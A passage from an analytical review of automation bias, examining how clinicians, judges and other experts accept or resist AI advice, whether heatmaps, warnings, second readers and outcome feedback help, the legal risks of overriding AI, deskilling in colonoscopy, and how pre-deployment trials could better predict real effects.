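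De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that whether people rely too much on a tool or distrust it depends on the type of task. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis or fault detection, where a fact exists and people can believe the machine has found it. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is often wrong. Bail scores are weak predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose areas under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A judge who has seen many such predictions fail may see little reason to defer to the next one. Yet Angelova and colleagues found that a fairly simple score outperformed most judges' overrides, so a judge is justified in distrusting a weak tool only if the judge can predict better.

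Differences in information probably matter too. A radiologist and an AI tool usually look at the same image, so when the AI reports nothing there may be little else to contradict it. The call workers also had the call itself, and judges have police statements and lawyers' arguments, which give them grounds to depart from a score. The extra information helped the call workers find children at risk, but most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions when they acted on theirs.

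Results may differ so much between courts because some institutions back the tool's recommendations more strongly than others. In Dane County, the judge could accept, change or ignore the recommendation. In Kentucky, the recommendation came from the state legislature and gave judges some protection from blame if a release went badly. If the Kentucky judges were trying to avoid blame, they would follow a bad recommendation for the same reason as a good one, whether or not they believed it. Some of the radiologists who looked for aneurysms described a similar legal pressure.

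## Do explanations, warnings, second readers and feedback stop the errors?

Safeguards against AI errors are mostly meant to change how experts use the tool's advice. A good safeguard helps experts tell right advice from wrong, but some may just make them warier of all advice, so that they catch more of the tool's errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

The CORA study of dermatology questions shows how easily wariness of AI can do more harm than good. The physicians had 48 chances to be misled and 171 to be corrected. If a safeguard had raised their resistance rate from 65% to 80%, they would have kept about seven more right answers, but a fall of just over four points in their adoption rate would have cancelled that gain.

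### Explanations and heatmaps

Explanations, such as heatmaps on X-rays, are meant to let experts check a tool's reasoning. In the experiment with deliberately biased models, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from being misled. In the CORA study, participants accepted wrong answers more often when the citations seemed to support them.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. The AI model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 hospital examinations of arms and hands. Each participant received three examinations and judged every image first without a heatmap and then with one. Finally, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination and its confidence as a percentage.

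| Share of correct judgements | Alone | With heatmap | With AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap made no difference when the AI was right. Its only statistically significant effect was to lower accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output, but not what that output was. If the model misses a fracture, the colour may lie elsewhere and draw attention away from the fracture.

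The AI's diagnosis had a larger effect, helping when it was right and hurting when it was wrong. That comparison is less reliable because participants judged single images in the first two columns and whole examinations in the third. A fracture may be visible in only one view, so some of the change could come from what participants were shown.

The model's stated confidence was also an unreliable guide to whether it was right. Its confidence was 83.6% when it correctly diagnosed one abnormality and 99.3% when it wrongly classified another abnormal examination as normal. A radiographer who relied on those figures would have trusted the AI more in the case it got wrong.

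Wrong advice reduced the students' accuracy more than the qualified radiographers' (9.6 points against 4.3). By the end, both groups' trust in the AI had fallen by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. But about 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone and only 3% on a diagnostic workstation, which may be why their unaided accuracy was close to chance. Heatmaps might help more when people can see the image properly.

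### Making experts think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think before accepting the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach, *cognitive forcing*, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose replacement ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some had to ask for it.

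These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the people who most needed help may have benefited least.

It is less clear that forcing helps experts. The physicians in the CORA study and the radiographers in Rainey's study answered before they saw the AI's output, and wrong advice still changed some of their answers. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's output first, so answering first may still have prevented some errors.

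The trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis with doctors who saw it first. Those who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, so doctors who kept their own opinion often kept one that was worse than GPT-4's. Answering first probably makes more sense when the tool is weaker or when following a wrong answer is especially dangerous. It also leaves a record of what the expert would have decided alone, which a hospital needs to measure adoption and resistance.

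### Warnings

A warning is much easier to add than a new workflow. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in the tissue-sample experiments described earlier, where a simulated AI was always wrong about one type of sample. In the first experiment, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the second and third, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

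| Experiment | What participants read | Affected samples misclassified with AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
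| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment offers only weak support for Vicente and Matute's recommendation to state the error rate rather than the accuracy, because the difference between the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy was not statistically significant. The group told "20% wrong" did significantly better only than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI.

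The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but barely helped in the third while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, people with the AI misclassified about 24% of the affected samples when warned and 32% when not, compared with 4% for people without the AI. By this rough estimate, the warning prevented a little under a third of the errors the AI added.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people after the AI was gone, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from the group that never had the AI, while the warned group did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not significant.

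The warning may have had so little effect because it told people what they already knew. In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both AI groups noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They needed to know *which* recommendations were wrong. A warning that named the unreliable type of sample might have worked better, but the experiments did not test one.

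The experiments also do not show what harm a warning might do. In the first experiment, warned students did as well as the others when the AI was right, but the task was so easy that they hardly needed its help. On a harder task, the same wariness could lead people to reject correct advice. More training does not guarantee protection either, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course.

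### A second reader

In the study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had already marked. The researchers chose at random who read first and whether to tell the second reader who that was.

The second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. When the researchers compared first reads that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. Yet the final decisions were less accurate:

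| | AI's first read | Final decision after AI | Human's first read | Final decision after human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Both results can be true because the AI left far more errors to correct. In 1,000 first reads, it would make about 260 errors and a human about 155. Suppose second readers correct 40% of the human errors, which is odds of 2 to 3. Doubling those odds to 4 to 3 means they correct 57% of the AI's errors. They would still leave about 111 of the AI's errors and 93 of the human ones, not counting any correct first reads they wrongly overturn.

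Most of the corrections removed the AI's false alarms. The second readers did much less to improve cancer detection. They raised sensitivity by less than two percentage points after the AI's first read, compared with about six after a human's. In 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but they never dismissed one that a colleague had correctly marked. These tumours were mostly small or faint. The second readers' scepticism about the AI spared healthy women false alarms, but it also seems to have led them to dismiss some real cancers.

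The second readers also rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, which presumably look more like cancer. Telling the readers who had made the first read raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. This is easy to do, but it might also make them quicker to dismiss correct marks.

A different threshold could have given the AI fewer false alarms, at the risk of more misses. The task also differed from ordinary screening, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer and readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. At a normal cancer rate, the readers would have recalled 208 women per 1,000 with the AI first and 168 with a human first, both several times the usual rate in European screening.

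The published figures are also inconsistent. By the full count of 1,760 double readings, 75% of the first reads were right, but an even mix of AI and human reads at the accuracies in the table should give 79%. The gap between the AI and the human first readers may therefore be smaller than it looks. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the tool.

### Learning from outcomes

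Experts might learn to distrust a faulty tool if they could see how its cases turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians unusually good conditions for learning this. They recruited 223 people online who said they were doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each participant decided whether to give an unproven drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and learned immediately whether each patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

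In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
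|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions helped make the false labels look true. They gave an effective drug to more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% in the other group. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. Hospital staff could be misled in the same way if they use a tool to decide who gets good care and then judge the tool by which patients do well.

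That can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. An average doctor there left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which should have raised doubts about the drug. The AI caused only part of the mistake, because people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better. No group in the study worked without labels, so the effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

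Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI about an unfamiliar disease may have been sensible. The doctors had no other information about the patients, and nobody told them whether anyone had validated the system. This is a good reason to follow the labels at first, but not to believe them after 60 results. The doctors' attitudes to AI didn't explain their behaviour either. In the first experiment, those who thought the system more reliable were no more influenced by its labels.

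Feedback in real clinics is usually slower and less complete. A radiologist who clears a woman with cancer may not learn of the mistake for a year or more, if at all. It would probably help more if hospitals collected the outcomes and showed staff how often the tool had been right for each type of case, so they didn't have to rely on memory, but Vinas and colleagues did not test this.

### The legal duty to oversee AI

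The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices and tools for police and courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police.

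When the Act passed in 2024, its rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses, including policing, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current text of the Act gives the dates in force.

Vicente and Matute cite legal scholars who object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills that overseers need. The experiments suggest that this is a serious gap. A developer could give users a general warning about automation bias, but in the tissue-sample task most of the harm remained after such a warning. Requiring two people to confirm a face match is a stronger safeguard, but both look at the same two faces, so a resemblance that misleads the first person may well mislead the second.

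### The legal risk of disagreeing

Experts who have the authority to override a tool may still be afraid to do so. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments with mock jurors led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the chest X-ray study with false AI labels. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with half when the AI had also missed it. In a second case, the AI had flagged a fatal lung cancer that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% sided against the radiologist.

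The AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist in these cases, so the results don't show that jurors punish doctors for rejecting bad advice. But doctors have to decide before they know whether the AI is right. In the screening clinic described at the start, about 90% of the tool's flags are false. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag could face a hostile jury, while a lawsuit over an unnecessary recall seems much less likely. Bernstein worries that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves, as some radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would. The results also suggest that a doctor who misses something is safer in court if the AI missed it too, which gives doctors little legal incentive to search further when the AI finds nothing.

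Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, that share fell from half to about a third once jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

How radiologists use AI may also affect whether people blame them. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 participants that used the same brain-bleed case as the earlier research, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

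Jurors therefore seem to reward the same habit that cognitive forcing encourages. This doesn't show that reading twice prevents errors, because the radiologist in the story missed the bleed either way. A hospital that adopted the practice mainly to avoid lawsuits would lose some of the time the AI was supposed to save, without knowing whether patients were safer.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product harms a patient even though they used it as intended. The association wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors by AI products that they require doctors to use. At present, a contract can shift responsibility to doctors. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of heart-screening software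 avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

The proposed protection would make it fairer to ask doctors to use tools they cannot fully check. But it covers doctors harmed by trusting the AI, whereas the mock jurors were harshest on doctors who had disagreed with it. If the law protected only doctors who followed the tool, they would have even more reason to accept its errors. To avoid that, the law would also have to protect doctors who override the AI for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

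## How well do tests before deployment predict the effect on experts?

Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy raised the *adenoma detection rate* by 8.1 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Results from routine practice are less impressive. A pooled analysis of non-randomised studies, cited in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant benefit for experienced doctors.

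Randomised trials are usually better evidence than studies of routine practice, so where the two disagree, the studies of routine practice may be wrong. But a hospital choosing a tool rarely has 20 trials of it. It may have only an accuracy figure and a reader study, in which experts judge stored cases with and without the tool. The net change in correct decisions depends on which errors the tool and the experts each make and on how the experts respond to the tool's advice, and both can differ between the test and the clinic.

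### How often the tool is wrong

Many of the experiments described so far, such as Dratsch's mammogram study, used advice that was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so they can't show how many patients a tool would harm.

A trial with a more accurate tool gives a very different impression. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases from microscope slides, once alone and once with an AI model's answer, with a four-week break between. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings:

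| Pathologist's answer when the model was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Right | 26 |
| Same wrong answer as the model, but right when working alone | 12 |
| Same wrong answer as the model, and also wrong when working alone | 81 |
| A different wrong answer | 1 |

So the model's wrong answer replaced a pathologist's right one in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. But the pathologists kept a right answer in at most 26 of 38 cases, or 68%, and that assumes they had been right without the model in all 26 readings in the top row. This is close to the 65% in the CORA study of dermatology questions. The 0.2% therefore does not show that these pathologists were good at resisting wrong advice.

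The harm also stayed low because the model was rarely wrong, and when it was, the pathologists had usually been wrong too. Working alone, they had made errors in at least 81 of those 120 readings (68%), compared with about 17% overall. Shared errors limit how much a tool can help, but they also leave fewer correct answers that it could lead experts to change.

Another hospital could expect the same result only if the model was wrong as rarely there and on the same kinds of cases. The trial provides little evidence about that, because the 120 readings probably come from just 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. Some of the 12 changes may also be ordinary inconsistency between two readings a month apart. In 20 other readings, pathologists who had been right alone were wrong with the AI without having taken a wrong answer from it.

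In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested a much less reliable model. They asked 28 people working in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Participants did this alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate. The model made substantial errors on about half the images. One way of sequencing DNA needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 560 assisted estimates, participants followed the model from a right estimate to a wrong one 38 times (7%), and from a wrong estimate to a right one 29 times.

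By that count, the advice did slightly more harm than good. But estimates moved closer to the truth on average: without time pressure, participants were off by 13.6 points alone and 11.7 with the AI. A vendor could truthfully report that its tool made estimates more accurate, even though a hospital that cared only about the 25% cut-off would have been better off without it.

The harmful switches were about 30 times as common in this experiment as in Guo's trial. Most of that difference probably comes from how often the models were wrong, so neither figure is a general rate of automation bias. A hospital also cannot safely apply the resistance rate from an experiment with many errors to a tool that rarely errs, because people may become wary when they keep seeing mistakes and may stop looking when they almost never see one, as happens with rare tumours.

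Reader studies also tend to give people unlimited time. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half the estimates. Harmful switches were no more common with the countdown (19 of 280 in each condition), but the AI's estimate influenced the final answer more. In a statistical model that treats each final answer as a mix of the person's own estimate and the AI's, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the person's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. After harmful switches, the final answers were also off by 28 points on average with the countdown and 19 without it, though with only 19 cases in each condition the difference could be chance. Pathologists in a busy laboratory face a long queue of cases rather than a countdown, and that pressure could have a larger or smaller effect.

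### Which experts benefit

If the effect varies between experts, a hospital might give the tool only to those who will gain from it. Seniority seems an obvious way to choose them. In Guo's trial, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 percentage points and senior ones by 4.4. In Rosbach's experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such patterns among 140 radiologists and found none that held up. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, each radiologist's average error was between 6 and 14 points. With AI, the change in that error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point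 decrease. After allowing for chance variation, the half who did best with the AI improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

Yu and colleagues then used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to try to predict which half each radiologist would be in. The group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the other group by 0.09. Predictions based on the radiologists' accuracy without the AI were no better.

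This last result is easy to get wrong. Suppose a radiologist has a bad day and misreads several X-rays that she would normally get right. If she reads them again with a useless tool, she will probably do better, and the tool will appear to have helped. A colleague who was lucky the first time will seem to get worse. Across many radiologists, the tool will appear to help the weakest most. To avoid this error, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error falsely appeared to add about 0.3 points of benefit.

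That trap can't explain Guo's result, because Guo and colleagues grouped pathologists by seniority, not test scores. A more likely explanation is the quality of the AI. Guo's model was right in nearly 98% of readings, so pathologists who had a wrong answer usually gained by following it, and the juniors had more wrong answers to replace. In Yu's experiment, the AI's average effect was close to zero, so weaker radiologists had less to gain. If this explanation is right, seniority may predict who benefits with one tool but not with another. Guo's trial also had only four pathologists in each group, all from one hospital.

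The size of the AI's error was a better predictor of its effect on radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, they got worse by nearly 17. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure each radiologist's response to the AI on realistic local cases before deciding who should have it. This is sensible but would take a lot of work, because an effect of about one point is hard to detect in one person. Participants in their study each read 60 patients' X-rays.

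### How experts change with use

A radiologist who has used a tool for a year may treat its advice quite differently from one who met it this morning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate what a tool does at first from what it does later. Each compares the average outcome at the same point in time under two different histories:

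| Effect | Outcome for experts who | Minus the outcome for experts who |
|---|---|---|
| Global | have had the tool for every case so far | have never had it |
| Immediate | get the tool for the first time now | have never had it |
| Habituation | have had the tool for every case so far | get it for the first time now |
| Skilling | had the tool until now and have just lost it | have never had it |

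It follows that:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time before they have ever used a tool, 88% on their first day with it, and 83% after six months. If the hospital then switched it off, they would be right 77% of the time. The immediate effect is +8 points, habituation is −5, the global effect is +3 and the skilling effect is −3. A short reader study would measure a gain of about 8 points, but after six months the gain would be 3.

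Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone why the benefit shrank. Doctors may have begun to follow the tool without thinking, or they may have started to ignore it, and these problems need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users to find out which happened. In other cases the immediate effect is negative and the effect of habituation is positive, because people need practice before the tool helps them. A short study would lead a hospital to reject a useful tool when the hospital might only have needed to train people on simulated cases first.

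Few trials test whether the effect of algorithmic advice changes with repeated use or persists after people lose the tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 (18.6%) examined either question. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the typical participant made 28 decisions. An AI program searched for and screened the trials, and a researcher checked the extracted data by hand. The search may have missed some trials, but the proportion is unlikely to be far off.

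Running a trial for longer does not necessarily solve the problem. In some trials, chance decides for each case whether the expert sees the advice, much as the Dane County bail trial used odd and even case numbers. An expert in such a trial uses the tool for only some cases and so never becomes as accustomed to it as one who uses it every time. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model of growing automation bias. In a long trial it approaches:

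error in the measured effect = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × h

Here p is the share of cases with advice, a is the tool's accuracy, and h is how much more often a fully accustomed expert agrees with the tool than a new user does. With advice on half the cases, an accuracy of 90% and an h of 20 percentage points, the trial would understate the tool's benefit in full use by 8 percentage points. The model assumes yes-or-no decisions and a tool that is usually right, so blind agreement raises average accuracy even though experts also accept more of the tool's errors. If experts instead grow tired of false alarms, the trial overstates the benefit. Imai and colleagues checked the Dane County trial for carry-over between cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

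### Whether doctors lose their skill

The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues concerns the skilling effect. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps. After that, whether the software was on or off depended on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed all of them. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

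Before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the adenomas they no longer found may have been mostly the less dangerous ones, though the study was too small to be sure.

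The doctors may also have found fewer adenomas for reasons other than the software. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. If the doctors were tired or hurried, they could have missed more adenomas even if the software had no effect on how they worked.

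Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the finding but interpret it as *skill reallocation*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, which is harmless unless the tool fails or is missing. They suggest that hospitals measure performance separately with and without the AI and schedule regular work with it switched off. However, the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else.

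In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues say they meant the study only to generate hypotheses. They also raise the possibility that earlier trials compared AI with a weakened control group. This would happen if using AI makes doctors worse without it and the same doctors work both with and without AI in the trial. In the invented example above, such a trial would show a gain of 6 points (83% against 77%), when the true gain over doctors who had never used the tool is 3. If the control groups in all 20 colonoscopy trials had the full 6-point fall seen in Poland, the software's real advantage would be about 2 points instead of 8. This assumption is extreme, but it would help explain why studies of routine practice find so little benefit.

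Pedersen and colleagues tested for lost skill in a different way. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
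| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate without it, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same at the end as at the start. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that any loss of skill fades once doctors stop using AI.

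The two studies may not disagree. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also had no group that never used AI, so ordinary learning during the study could have hidden some loss of skill. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

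### New patients, new versions and new thresholds

A tool might perform differently than it did in a test, even if experts behaved the same way. Guo and colleagues ran their model on 1,357 new patients without retraining it. On some tasks it did better than it had on stored cases. But when it predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, its area under the curve fell from 0.975 to 0.849. It missed 8 of the 86 patients whose cancer had spread and raised false alarms for 95 of the 300 whose cancer had not.

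The false alarm rate depended heavily on the type of tumour. Among patients without spread, the model wrongly flagged 4 of 107 with the earliest forms of adenocarcinoma, but 91 of 193 with other tumours. At those rates, the same software with the same threshold would wrongly flag 21% of patients without spread at a hospital where 60% of them had the earliest forms, and 38% at a hospital where 20% did. Guo's trial with eight pathologists did not include this task, so its average gain of 8.5 points does not show how they would have handled these errors.

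A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. Guo and colleagues proposed that when the model is confident that a sample taken during surgery is malignant, a second pathologist need not review it. To set the threshold, they chose the lowest score at which at least 99% of such calls were right. On 271 new patients, the rule covered 225 samples, and the model was right about 223 of them. But they chose the score using these same patients, which tends to make a rule look more accurate than it is.

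The target also depends on how common cancer is. At least 223 of the 271 samples were malignant. At a hospital where only half were malignant, the same score would be right at most 96% of the time, so about one in 25 fast-tracked samples would be benign, instead of one in 112. The second pathologist, who might have noticed the error, would no longer review these samples. The updated sepsis model likewise needed very different thresholds in different health systems.

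Updates are even harder to plan for, because a better model can make experts' decisions worse. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 100 cases that experts would have got right on their own. They know its weak spots and keep their own answer in 80 of these cases, so the advice leads them into 20 errors. A new version gives wrong advice in only 60 such cases, but these are of an unfamiliar kind, so the experts keep their own answer in only half of them and make 30 errors. The update makes their decisions worse overall unless it also helps them correct at least 10 more of their own errors.

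A change in experts' behaviour alone can turn a tool's benefit into a harm. At a hypothetical hospital whose patients are hard for the tool to assess, experts might get 100 chances to correct a mistake and 150 chances to be misled. At the rates from the CORA study, they would adopt correct advice 64.3% of the time and resist wrong advice 64.6% of the time, gaining about 64 right answers and losing about 53, for a net gain of 11. If resistance fell to 35%, as it did in that study when the AI's citations seemed to support its answer, they would lose more than 97 right answers and end up with about 33 fewer than without the tool. More persuasive citations would probably also raise the adoption rate, to about 77% judging by the same study, but the experts would still get about 21 fewer answers right than without the tool.

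The estimate from a small reader study is too imprecise to distinguish these situations. At a resistance rate of 57%, the hospital gains as many correct decisions as it loses. The CORA study's estimate of 64.6% is based on 48 decisions, so its confidence interval is wide, at roughly 50% to 77%. Within that interval, the hospital's result could range from a net loss of 11 correct decisions to a net gain of 30.

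### Tests that might predict better

The audit of a hospital's own cases that Amoei and colleagues propose would show how much the tool's errors overlap with the experts', but not how the experts would respond to the tool's advice. Asking them is not a reliable way to find out. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at judging how such tools affect them.

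Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design called a *stepped double wedge* to measure how behaviour changes. Some experts always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with experts who have never had the tool gives the immediate effect, and comparing new users with long-term users gives habituation. Results from experts who have just stopped show the skilling effect, which the colonoscopy studies had to estimate without random assignment.

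The design needs a lot of experts. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which automation bias grew over time. The design estimated a tool's average benefit more accurately than randomising individual cases only if the trial had at least 175 experts when habituation was strong, or more than 3,600 when it was weak. The typical trial in their review had 89 experts. A smaller trial could still be worth running, because randomising individual cases gives no simple way to measure the other three effects. The design also requires that experts don't influence one another, which is unlikely if they share an office, so researchers may have to randomise whole departments or hospitals. The tool must also stay the same throughout the trial, but language models often change because developers update them and some adapt to the individual user.

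Ordinary tests have another weakness: they average over good and bad advice. Morey and colleagues address this with *Joint Activity Testing*, in which people work with the tool on cases chosen so that it performs well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest, and the researchers report results for each level separately. They tested 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses on ten past intensive-care cases each. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and the researchers scored them on whether they were more concerned about the patients who had needed emergency care. Some saw an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, some saw the AI's notes on the patient's vital signs, and others saw both or neither.

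When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without it. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so nurses should have been able to correct its errors, but participants often gave up their own correct judgement on those cases. Adding the notes to the estimates made no significant difference.

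If a test reports results separately for each level of tool performance, a hospital can reweight them for its own conditions. Suppose staff make 6 more correct decisions per 100 cases when the tool performs well, 1 more when it is mediocre and 20 fewer when it is badly wrong. If the hospital expects these situations in 90%, 8% and 2% of cases, it will gain about 5 correct decisions per 100. If a new scanner or a different group of patients changes the mix to 60%, 15% and 25%, it will lose about 1 per 100. The hospital could work this out without repeating the experiment, as long as it tracked how often the tool was wrong.

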